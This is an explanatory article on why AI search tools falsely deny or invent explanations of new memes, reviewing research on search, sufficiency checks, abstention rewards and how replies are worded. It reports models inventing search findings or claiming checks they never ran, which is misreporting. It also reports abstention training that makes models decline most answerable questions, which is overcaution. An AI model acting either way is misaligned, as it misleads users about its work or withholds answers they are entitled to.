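- The first tool denies that the meme exists.
- The second assumes that it exists and guesses what it means. For real memes, one guess in five is right.
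- The third replies that it found nothing and can't tell whether the meme exists.

The search finds 15 of the 50 real memes. Each tool must use its own rule for the other 35 and for the 50 invented ones.

| Reply after an empty search | Invented memes not accepted as real (of 50) | Real memes accepted as real (of 50) | False replies (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't exist" | 50 | 15 | 35 |
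| A guess at the meaning | 0 | 50 | 78 |
| "I found nothing" | 50 | 15 | 0 |

A tool that denies everything it can't find gets a perfect score on a test of only invented memes, while a tool that guesses gets zero. If the test instead uses only real memes and checks whether the tool accepts them, the guessing tool gets a perfect score and the denying tool gets 30%. The guessing tool's perfect score is misleading because it invents the wrong meaning for 28 of the real memes it accepts.

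The tool that denies a meme exists and the tool that says it found nothing get the same score on both tests, although the first makes 35 false statements and the second makes none. A test can tell them apart only if it includes real obscure memes and counts denials separately from abstentions.

The mix of questions also affects which tool looks better. If 90 of the 100 memes were real, the denying tool would make 63 false statements and the guessing tool about 60. If only 10 were real, the denying tool would make 7 and the guessing tool about 96. A single error rate depends heavily on how many invented memes the testers include, so they should report the error rates for real and invented memes separately.

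Better search would prevent only some of these errors. If it found 70% of the real memes instead of 30%, the denying tool's errors would fall from 35 to 15. The guessing tool would still explain all 50 invented memes, because there are no pages about them to find. A company could therefore improve its tool's score by making it deny more if the test used only invented memes, or guess more if the test used only real ones.

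## What changes to searching and reading reduce the errors?

Many of the errors described so far begin before the model writes anything, so developers can try to prevent them by improving what it reads. Researchers have tested some of the methods below much more thoroughly than others, and hardly any tests involve slang or memes.

### Forcing a search

A rule can make the tool search whenever a question concerns something recent or unfamiliar. In Kale's results, GPT-5 mini was right on about 78% of the questions it searched for and on none of those it didn't. If forced searches had worked equally well, its overall score would have risen by a roughly estimated 10 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which skipped fewer searches, would have gained about four points. Each extra search would have cost about a cent.

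Searching can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On Kale's older questions, where search was optional, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search 681 times. It got 295 of these questions right only with search and 33 right only without it. Forced searches would probably have a lower ratio of corrected to spoiled answers, since they would include questions the model already answers well.

A rule that recognizes which questions need a search is harder to write. Low confidence is a poor signal, because a model can be as confident in an outdated answer as in a current one. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models to predict whether a fact, such as who coaches a team, had changed since the model's cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier scored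 the changed one higher 80–93% of the time, while methods based on confidence or correctness did little better than chance. In a simulation that allowed lookups for only 20% of questions, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first word.

This method requires access to a model's internal activity, and the models tested had cutoffs no later than June 2024. It also detects changes in known kinds of facts, but a new meme has no earlier answer that could be outdated. A rule based on unfamiliar names would miss a meme named after an ordinary phrase. Since each search costs a cent, a cruder rule may be better for memes. The model would search whenever a question is about what people are saying or sharing, even if the words are familiar.

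### Giving the model today's date

A date is easy to add to a prompt, but its position matters. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested this using Vietnam's reform of July 1, 2025, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34. At least 20 of the 67 models tested had learned both the old and new maps, but most of these used the old one by default. Fourteen of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers to plain questions about old addresses.

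Putting today's date in the system prompt often failed to change this. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Starting the question with a phrase such as "as of November 2026" worked better: with reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. With the date in the system prompt instead, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 (a Chinese model) had done so in 70–78% of their answers. These comparisons used 80 addresses and a single run each, and the researchers planned them only after seeing their first results.

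The date also made Kimi-K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, assign some places to a neighboring province when their province had not changed. Phan and Nguyen also cite *Dating the Model* (2026), which found that changing only the date in the system prompt can shift scores on unrelated tests by up to 14 points.

Stating the date is more reliable than giving the model a clock to check. When Phan and Nguyen gave six models a date tool without telling them to use it, five never did. But in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), agents checked a clock in 93.5% of replies when a user resumed an old conversation without giving the date. They may have checked more often because the time is more obviously relevant to a resumed conversation than to a question about an address.

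None of Phan and Nguyen's models had web search, and a date can only help a model recall something it has learned. For this week's meme, the date can show which days "this week" covers and indicate that the model's knowledge is out of date. That is not always enough, because Walters and colleagues stated the date in every prompt, including the one that produced the outdated answer about PayPal.

A model can also lose track of the date while it searches. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on 320 Chinese questions whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. The best models scored about 46%. One recurring error was treating a past date found during the search as the present. For example, an agent asked for the average temperature over the past three days in the city that hosted a 2025 summit might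 use the days before the summit. Walters and colleagues found a modest gain from repeating the whole question, so repeating the date after the search results could also help.

### Writing better queries

A search can fail because of a poor query even when the question is clear. In one of Kale's examples, a model asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016 searched for "OKF CEO", which shortened the name and left out the year. It answered Renata Avila instead of Pavel Richter.

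*RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes a way to keep such details. Semantic search, which compares meanings instead of exact words, often handles dates badly, so the model separates the question into the names it mentions, the topic without any time words, and a time window. The system can then match the names and topic against the text and the window against the pages' dates.

Searching within a time window is safer than always preferring new pages. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a test on legal questions, models with web search did substantially better on recent law than on older law. This is consistent with the search engine favoring current versions of statutes even when the question concerns an earlier one. A tool that always preferred new pages could make a similar mistake when asked about a forum joke from 2011.

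Extra details can help when the subject is rare. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) tests models on facts added to or changed in the public database Wikidata between May and August 2025. The larger models averaged 18.8% on questions about a single fact and 21.0% on questions that combined several clues, even though the second kind should be harder. The paper's explanation is that the single-fact questions more often concerned rare or new subjects, and the extra clues in the other questions helped the search find the right subject. A query for a meme could likewise include the platform, the person in the clip or an object in the picture.

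These details should come from the user or from pages already found, not from guesses. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents based more than half of their queries on their own hypotheses. Agents scored 25–40 points lower on its questions about facts less than 90 days old than on an older test, BrowseComp. On BrowseComp, they could often guess the answer from memory and then search for confirmation. An agent that guesses what a new meme means may search for that guess and find pages that seem to support it.

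Rewriting questions can also introduce errors. When Phan and Nguyen had a DeepSeek model rewrite questions before other models answered them, outdated answers became less common. But the rewriter added the old province as a fact to 7 of 80 questions, and accuracy fell by 8–12 points on places that had not changed provinces.

For slang, the tool should therefore search for the user's exact words as well as its rewritten queries. It can also try the phrase in quotation marks, its hashtag, common misspellings, and queries in the language of the people who use it. It can limit some searches to likely sites, but it should run at least one without that limit, to avoid another error like the one about PayPal. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent that can run up to five different queries at once and search its collection for exact text. Nobody appears to have measured how much such variants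 help with slang. Five queries would cost about five cents and return more irrelevant text for the model to read.

### Opening the pages

Opening pages can prevent errors caused by incomplete or outdated snippets. Walters and colleagues found far fewer stale answers when models cited a page they had opened, and nearly as few (1.7%) when they opened a page without citing it. Zhou and colleagues attribute 20% of their agents' failures to relying on snippets, so requiring the agents to open pages could have prevented at most that share, and probably less, because some pages would have been hard to read or wouldn't have contained the answer.

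A developer can use the system prompt to tell the model not to rely on search snippets alone. The prompt in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives today's date, warns that snippets are "NOT reliable", and tells the model to fetch the actual page.

Opening every result would be slow, would fill the prompt with text, and would often be unnecessary, since Kale's models did well with summaries of just two Google results. A sensible compromise is to open pages when the snippets disagree, when they mention the subject without explaining it, or when the model is about to deny something. A false denial is serious enough to justify reading one or two more pages.

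### Checking whether the text is enough

Search results can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, proposes checking for this directly. It defines retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient.

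The definition does not require the answer to be true, so the satirical article about eating rocks would count as sufficient. This check can catch missing evidence, but a tool needs another way to detect bad evidence.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, working as the checker, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Having the tool abstain whenever the checker found the text insufficient would lose correct answers, because models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly by using what they already knew, filling in a missing step or guessing. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the checker's verdict with the model's own confidence and had the model answer only when the combined score was high enough. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%, depending on the model, though in one case it made no difference. Abstaining on the checker's verdict alone would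 probably lose fewer correct answers with new memes, because a model seldom knows the answer already.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show why a separate check is useful. They told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0–99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The researchers then built a checker called RINSE, which works before the main model writes anything. It adds up three scores:

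- how well the passages cover each part of the question
- whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer
- whether a small language model, reading the passages together, treats them as sufficient

Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, RINSE rated the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time on average. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 78.4%. The test most relevant to new topics used invented news events, which no model could have memorized. RINSE scored 77.3% on that test, while methods that judged the evidence from a generated answer scored 50–52%, about the same as chance. RINSE typically took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

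The practical gain was smaller. When RINSE decided whether each of the 12 models should answer, the share of questions with insufficient evidence that they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%. For questions with sufficient evidence, the share also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. In a set of 100 questions, half of each kind, that means about six fewer unsupported answers and four fewer answers to questions that the passages did cover.

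### Searching again and knowing when to stop

A sufficiency check is more useful if the system responds to a failed check by searching again instead of immediately declining to answer. The checker in *S2G-RAG* (2026) labeled 31.6% of sufficient evidence insufficient but made the opposite mistake only 6.44% of the time. With error rates like these, most mistakes lead to an unnecessary search rather than an unsupported answer. These figures come from a standard set of Wikipedia questions, not from recent or obscure topics.

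The check can also identify what to look for next. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes Certify, a method that collects the facts stated in the pages and works out what follows from them, using the same kind of Horn rules that Reiter studied in databases. If the answer follows, the tool can reply. If a link is missing, Certify identifies it and the tool searches for it. For example, one page might connect a phrase with a video and another might connect the video with a date, while neither explains why people repeat the phrase. The tool should then search for that explanation. On three standard sets of multi-step questions, Certify was more accurate at deciding whether to answer than the search agents and sufficiency checkers it was compared with.

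The second query needs to differ from the first without changing the subject. *TechRAG* (2026), a system for technical literature, rewords the query when the evidence is weak and requires the new results to share at least 30% of their terms with the original question. This keeps the search on topic, but a similar rule might reject a good page about a meme if the page uses slang the user did not know.

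The benefit of searching again seems to vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was seldom right after a second search in Kale's tests, but GPT-5 was still right on 69.2% of the questions where it searched twice.

A tool also needs a rule for stopping, since extra searching costs money and can make a model less likely to abstain. After each text search, *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), a system for questions about images, has the model answer, refine the query, or stop and say that it lacks the information. *KARL* (2026) found that models often retrieved all the necessary evidence early and then kept searching. Training reduced the unnecessary searching but did not eliminate it.

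### Training models to search

KARL was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward, usually for a correct final answer. The model can learn when to search, what to ask and when to stop without anyone writing a rule for each case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes ReZero, a method that rewards a model for trying again after a failed search. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes other methods that reward correct answers reached with fewer searches or teach the model an explicit "stop" action.

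LiveSearchBench compared Search-R1, a method of this kind, with plain retrieval, which gives the model up to three passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about facts from mid-2025. The Search-R1 results are from the version with the higher average.

| Model | All questions, plain retrieval | All questions, Search-R1 | Single facts, plain retrieval | Single facts, Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
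| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16.1 | 21.0 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.4 | 25.0 | 35.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.6 | 28.4 | 34.7 | 29.3 |

Training improved the overall score by only 2–6 points. On questions about a single new fact, which most resemble "What is this meme?", the two larger models did worse with Search-R1 than with plain retrieval. The differences were 11 and 8 questions out of 150, so they may be due to chance. The models are also small and old by current standards. Even so, the results give little reason to expect this kind of training to solve the problem of rare, recent subjects.

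Training a model to search less is especially risky for subjects that change. *SAAS* (2026) compares a model's attempts with search on and off to work out which training questions need a search, then penalizes unnecessary searches. It adds the penalties only after the model has learned to reason well, so that the model doesn't simply stop searching to avoid them. But a model that has learned to answer a question from memory could give a stale answer if the facts change after the product is released.

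Training can teach a model to write better queries, but the search engine and the way it selects and returns text generally stay the same, as *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) points out. A model trained this way still can't find a page that isn't in the search engine's index.

### A worked search

The following example is fictional. On Saturday, December 5, 2026, someone asks a search tool, "Why is everyone commenting 'wet paint' this week?" A week earlier, a clip appeared in which a man reads a "wet paint" sign and then sits on the bench beneath it. People now comment "wet paint" under posts by anyone who ignores an obvious warning.

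Wet paint is a familiar term, so a rule that looks for unfamiliar names would not trigger a search, but the words "this week" should trigger one. The tool adds the date to the question and sets a time window of November 25 to December 5, in case the user noticed the joke late.

| Step | Query or page | What the tool finds | What it should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet paint comment meaning | Drying times, safety signs and a dictionary entry | Search for the exact phrase as a meme |
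| 2 | "wet paint" meme | A 2019 page about a photo of a handprint on a freshly painted door | Reject it because of its date, and search within the time window |
| 3 | "wet paint" TikTok comments November 2026 | Reposts of a clip, with captions that mention a bench but do not explain the joke | Add "bench" to the query |
| 4 | "wet paint" bench video explained | A forum thread from December 1 whose snippet shows only someone asking what the joke means | Open the thread |
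| 5 | The forum thread | A reply that explains the joke and links to the original clip | Open the clip's page |
| 6 | The clip's page | A date of November 28, a caption describing the scene, and comments that use the phrase as the reply explained | Stop and answer |

A tool that stopped after the first step might conclude that no such meme exists. Stopping after the second would be worse in one respect, because the tool could cite a real page about the wrong joke. That page could easily pass a sufficiency check because it plausibly explains a "wet paint" meme, and only the time window shows that it doesn't answer the question.

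The third step shows that people are using the phrase, so a denial would now contradict the evidence. The step does not explain the joke, but it provides the word "bench", which leads to the thread. The model could hardly have guessed that word, and a query based on a guess might have led back to the handprint.

The forum thread supplies the explanation, and the clip's page confirms the date and how people use the phrase. The tool should stop there, because further searches would mostly find more reposts. Its four searches would cost about four cents, plus the cost of processing the text. If the fourth search had failed, it would have been reasonable to try one or two more with different wording or another index. If those had failed too, the tool should have reported that people are using the phrase but that it could not find out why.

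### Pages that no search can find

Every step in the example works only if the index contains the reposts, the thread and the clip's page. In the earlier example, where the index covered 40% of new memes, perfect queries would raise search recall only from 30% to 40%. Doubling the index's coverage would raise it to 60%, even with the same imperfect queries. If most failures come from missing pages, faster crawling or a license to search a platform such as Reddit could help more than better queries.

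LiveSearchBench also suggests indexes that better account for freshness and alternative names, but does not test them. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much answers about new memes improve with faster indexing or licensed access. Crawling more often puts more load on websites. Licenses cost money and may exclude companies that can't obtain one.

A system could also fetch new pages only when its stored ones are inadequate, but it first has to detect that they are. Chen, Hua and Xiao point out that a semantic search always returns the passages closest to the query, even if the answer lies outside its index. A sufficiency check can detect that those passages are inadequate and trigger a search of the live web.

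Search will still miss some material, including private conversations on Discord and many posts deleted within minutes. A joke may also have no written explanation because everyone who shares it already understands it. In some of these cases, the user can paste in the post or describe the video, which gives the model evidence that no search could have found.

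## How can a tool be made to say "I did not find it"?

Even a good search sometimes returns nothing useful about a real meme, and the model then has to say that it did not find the meme. Developers can train the model to do this, instruct it to, or have the search tool report when a search fails. Each method can reduce false answers but can also make the model decline questions it could have answered.

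### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

If reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, the model learns to guess. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong, which is the 50% threshold in Kalai and colleagues' penalty formula.

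During training, the model attempts each question several times, and replies that score above the average for that question become more likely. If every attempt is either wrong or an abstention, abstaining scores above average and becomes more common. A correct attempt raises the average, which weakens this effect and can reverse it. A fixed reward for abstaining can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easier ones.

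The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The model received retrieved documents with each question.

| Points for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
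| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 removed 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about 4 correct ones. Raising it again to +0.5 removed fewer than 4 more wrong answers and 6 more correct ones, so most of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers.

TruthRL also did well on questions that almost no method could answer. It declined to answer 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while some models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong.

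### Training that makes a model too cautious

The same reward can produce much more abstention in a different set-up. *KARL*, which describes a training method from Tsinghua University (not the search agent of the same name), used TruthRL's reward as a comparison. Llama 3.1 8B trained with this reward abstained 53.6% of the time without retrieval on NaturalQuestions, a set of Google users' questions. Wei and colleagues got about 25% with the same model, reward and test, but trained on CRAG instead of NaturalQuestions.

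Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B became even more cautious in the Tsinghua experiment. It abstained on 83.0% of the questions and answered 11.9% correctly, whereas a version trained only for accuracy answered 37.0% correctly. So on at least a quarter of the questions, the accuracy-trained version gave the right answer while the cautious version abstained or answered wrongly.

The Tsinghua researchers' remedy is to reward abstention only when none of the model's attempts at a question is correct. If any attempt is correct, they penalize abstaining as much as a wrong answer. With this rule, Llama answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.9% under TruthRL's reward, but its wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 16.7%.

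A search agent rewarded for abstaining can end up abstaining on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for abstaining. The model had not yet learned to search, and it ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions.

A reward this small can have a large effect because the training method compares attempts at the same question and rescales the differences in their scores. Early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scores highest. After rescaling, its 0.05-point advantage counts as much as a 0.5-point advantage would.

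Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse in two ways. They first taught the model to search, using 5,000 examples from a stronger model. They also made the abstention reward depend on *p*, the share of attempts at a question that an earlier version of the model had got right. The basic reward is:

reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*<sup>γ</sup>

The researchers call γ the "courage" factor, and a lower value encourages more answers. At their preferred setting of 0.2, the model gets 0.13 points for abstaining on a question it answers correctly half the time, and 0.45 on one it answers correctly 5% of the time. Abstaining is therefore the better choice only when the chance of a correct answer is below about 25%. The system also adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains more or less often than expected.

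This version answered 52.9% of questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for a model with no abstention reward, and gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. With a fixed reward of 0.2 instead of one adapted to each question, the model gave about as many wrong answers but answered only 48.8% of questions correctly.

These experiments used small models and standard question sets, so they do not show how well the training would work on new memes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward based on past success could make a model decline more questions about minority cultures or in languages with little training data. For the same reason, a model that has usually failed on obscure memes might decline questions about them even when a search would find the answer.

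### Do models decline when the text lacks the answer?

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice when the text they are given cannot support an answer. It took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or the text in 176 ways, such as removing a necessary fact or adding a contradictory one. Each model had to answer or give a code for the reason it could not.

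The test covered over 30 models. Claude 4 Sonnet did best when given one document, declining to answer for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 47.4%.

These scores understate how often models declined, because a refusal with the wrong reason counted as a failure. In the one-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Missing information was one of the easiest reasons for models to identify, and they often gave it when the real problem was something else. Models might therefore handle an empty search better than the headline scores suggest.

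A newer test comes closer to the problem of a new meme. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*, using a copy of its wiki from March 31, 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about real additions to the game that the wiki documented only after that date, so the copy could not cover them and, in most cases, neither could the model's training data.

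One question was how much protection copper horse armor provides. Only Gemma 4 31B's reply counted as a correct abstention. It replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and gives no protection. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, invented a figure of 8 points, but the correct number was 4.

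| Search | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds of searching | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first search helped models both answer questions and recognize when information was missing. Further searches added almost no accuracy but made models abstain less. In one case, gpt-oss-120b correctly abstained on a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

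Adding both query rewriting and reranking, in which a second model reorders the results by relevance, also made all 12 models tested less likely to decline to answer when they should have. Developers who improve a tool's search should therefore retest how it handles questions with no answer.

Larger and newer models were not reliably better at abstaining when they lacked information. Some recent families, including Qwen3.5, often denied that the item existed. Without retrieval, reasoning before answering significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where reasoning could be turned on or off, and raised the rate in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials. With retrieval, the effect of reasoning varied by model.

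The researchers did not tell the models that the game might contain items newer than their information. Adding a sentence about this would be easy, but this test did not measure whether it would reduce denials.

Here too, training specifically for abstention led models to decline many answerable questions. One small model, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to explain what is missing after it declines, which would make a refusal more useful. In Thakur and colleagues' test, however, this model also abstained more but answered fewer of the answerable questions.

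*The Future of Facts* (2026) found that, among larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer more often when a question was harder, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. None of the models declined when asked whether a given statement was correct. That may matter for questions such as "Is this a real meme?", which also invite a yes or no.

### Telling the model that the search failed

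Most searches return something, so a model may not notice when one has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when the search tool explicitly reports the failure. They used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and could remove the pages that held the answer to each question.

The researchers compared ordinary search results with two kinds of message. One read "No reliable results were found for this query" and added that the index might lack the information. The other also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". In a separate condition, the researchers left the search results unchanged but used the system prompt to instruct the model to answer "unknown" if it lacked supporting evidence. The table shows how often four models abstained when the answer was missing, averaged over the two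 question sets.

| What the developer changes | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 28% | 2% | 1% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 19% | 36% | 14% | 21% |
| Message explaining the failure | 94% | 57% | 3% | 4% |
| Message that also suggests what to do | 97% | 81% | 5% | 6% |

The messages worked very well for Qwen and fairly well for Haiku, but the stronger Claude models mostly answered from memory. With Qwen, an empty results list worked almost as well as the explanation, but with Haiku it worked somewhat less well. Showing the usual results with a warning that they might be unreliable had almost no effect on either model.

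Answering from memory was often useful. After the message explaining the failure, Opus still answered about 45% of the questions correctly, because it already knew many of the facts. The system prompt mostly suppressed correct answers from memory, which fell by about 16 percentage points, while wrong answers fell by only about 4. The tradeoff would probably be better for questions about this week's memes, since the model would know little about them.

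Search-R1, the trained search agent from the previous section, ignored the messages almost entirely. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after receiving them, its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. Chandradevan and colleagues point out that Search-R1's training never rewarded it for answering "unknown".

The researchers knew which answers were missing in these tests, but a real search tool has to guess. The most sensitive detector they tried used a language model to judge the results. It reported a failure for 61–71% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 28–36% of the answerable ones. Each false alarm can lead a model that obeys the message to withhold a correct answer.

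An instruction alone can work well when the task is simple and the model has no useful memory to fall back on. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older GPT models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. On 50 test items, unsupported answers fell from 38% to zero for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to zero for GPT-4o. Each of these two models also declined one of the ten questions it should have answered. With so few items, the rate of such refusals could easily be much higher or lower in practice.

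Hintsanen also tested a separate program that blocked an answer if repeated attempts disagreed or had little connection to the supplied text. It blocked no answers to the answerable questions, but it often missed errors when two sources conflicted, because the model consistently repeated one of them. The same weakness could let a tool confidently repeat an outdated page.

### What companies tell their models

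The companies publish only part of what they tell their search tools. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes a core prompt that it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions for chats with search on. The software developer Willison asked Claude about this, and it replied that guidelines for searching and citing are in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one agrees with Anthropic's page.

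Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which reproduces the English prompt of September 1, lists the company's products with a note that "details may have changed". Under the prompt, Claude should send users to Anthropic's website for anything not on the list, so a missing product is treated as unknown rather than nonexistent. A similar rule for memes would have the model treat its search results as an incomplete list too.

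Other parts of the prompt could make a full explanation harder, because Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief and, after using tools, to state the answer in one or two sentences. Claude can report a failed search in that space, but can't describe at length where it looked.

Anthropic has also used prompts to prevent particular false denials. The prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration. Willison explains that the model would otherwise deny this. Anthropic dropped the statement for Claude 4.7, whose knowledge extends to January 2026. The Claude Opus 5 prompt describes a suspension, connected with export controls, that happened after the model's cutoff. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the suspension if asked, and to check for newer information when it can search.

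Such notices make sense for events that many users will ask about. They can't cover every meme, because someone at the company has to know about an event before writing the notice.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models, ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one. OpenAI revised the guidelines in October 2026. The ranking favors abstaining when a model is unsure, but a model that confidently treats a missing search result as proof that the content does not exist would not classify its denial as a wrong answer.

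### Four replies to the same empty search

*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test for research agents, distinguishes "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Other replies fall between these two and sound similar but make different claims.

| Reply | What it claims | When it is false |
|---|---|---|
| "It does not exist" | The meme is not real | If the meme exists anywhere |
| "There is no evidence for it" | Nobody has any evidence of the meme | If even one post documents it |
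| "I found nothing about it" | This tool looked and found nothing | If no search ran, or the tool overlooked a result |
| "I searched these sources on this date and found nothing; it may be too new or not indexed" | Particular searches failed, and there are possible reasons | If the tool did not search those sources, or overlooked a result |

"There is no evidence for it" is a much stronger claim than an empty search can support, even though it sounds cautious. A tool may say this when it simply has no evidence, while the user takes it to mean that none exists. In the earlier example, yesterday's meme was still 86% likely to be real after an empty search, so a flat denial would usually be wrong, and saying there is no evidence would often be wrong too.

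"I found nothing about it" is usually the best short reply if the tool ran a search, because it describes only what the tool did. But the user can't tell from it whether the tool read ten relevant forums or ran one poor query.

The longest reply gives the user something to check, and the date matters because a page may appear later, but these details have to be true. In *The Future of Facts*, Gemini models often claimed to "check" a database before answering, although the researchers believe no web search took place. The application should therefore fill in the queries and the date from its own records, not from the model's recall. It should also avoid saying "I searched Reddit" if it only searched an index that may lack most Reddit threads.

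A tool also needs a reason to suggest that something "may be too new" to find. The suggestion makes sense for a joke the user saw this morning, but it would give undue credibility to a supposedly famous meme from 2011 or a report that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed.

Some researchers want tools to deny more firmly. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) argues that a research agent should "confidently prove non-existence" when its searches find nothing. One of its tests asks about an invented Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation, and the agent has to reject the premise. A firm denial may be reasonable there if the agent can search a complete list of the bank's reports. But a general rule of denying after empty searches would teach agents the closed-world error described earlier. Thakur and colleagues instead count an unsupported denial as a failure, even if it is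 true.

The experiments in this section scored the replies but did not measure what readers concluded from them. Someone who believes the tool has searched the whole web could reasonably take "I found nothing" as a denial. Adding a short phrase such as "but it may still exist" would make the meaning clearer, though people might learn to ignore a caveat that appears on every answer.

Replies that first admit a lack of information and then deny that the item exists are probably worse. Thakur and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of replies, and most of the disagreements were about these mixed replies. If careful annotators find them hard to classify, ordinary users may too. Another AI system that reads such a reply may pass on only the denial.

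### What a reader can do about a denial

About a third of US adults who get news from chatbots say they have trouble telling what is true, according to a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. A reader who doubts a denial can usually check it in a few minutes.

The first step is to check whether a search ran. A list of sources or a notice that the tool is searching is better evidence than the tool's statement that it has checked. If neither appears, the user can turn on web search, through a setting in Claude or Search in ChatGPT's tools menu, and ask again. Starting a new conversation is better than arguing, since models are more likely to defend an answer they have already given. It also helps to ask what the tool can find about a phrase rather than what the phrase means, since asking for a meaning may lead the tool to invent one.

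The next step is to search for the exact phrase, in quotation marks, in an ordinary search engine and read the results themselves instead of the AI summary above them. If the phrase uses common words, it can help to add the platform, a person or an object from the post. A second search engine may have pages that the first one lacks.

A reader can look up a meme on Know Your Meme, including in entries that its editors have not yet confirmed. A missing entry proves little in the meme's first few days. The platform where the meme appeared is often a better place to look, especially while logged in, because a search tool may not have access to the same posts. It helps to sort the results by date if possible. Several posts by unrelated people show that a phrase is in use, even if none explains where it came from.

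If a page turns up, the reader can give the tool the link and ask it to quote the passage that describes the meme. The quotation makes it easy to check whether the tool opened the page. If the tool can't read the page, the reader can paste the text or describe the video. The tool will probably change its answer, but the new answer is not independent confirmation. Chatbots can accept false details that a user supplies, so the reader still has to judge whether the page is reliable.
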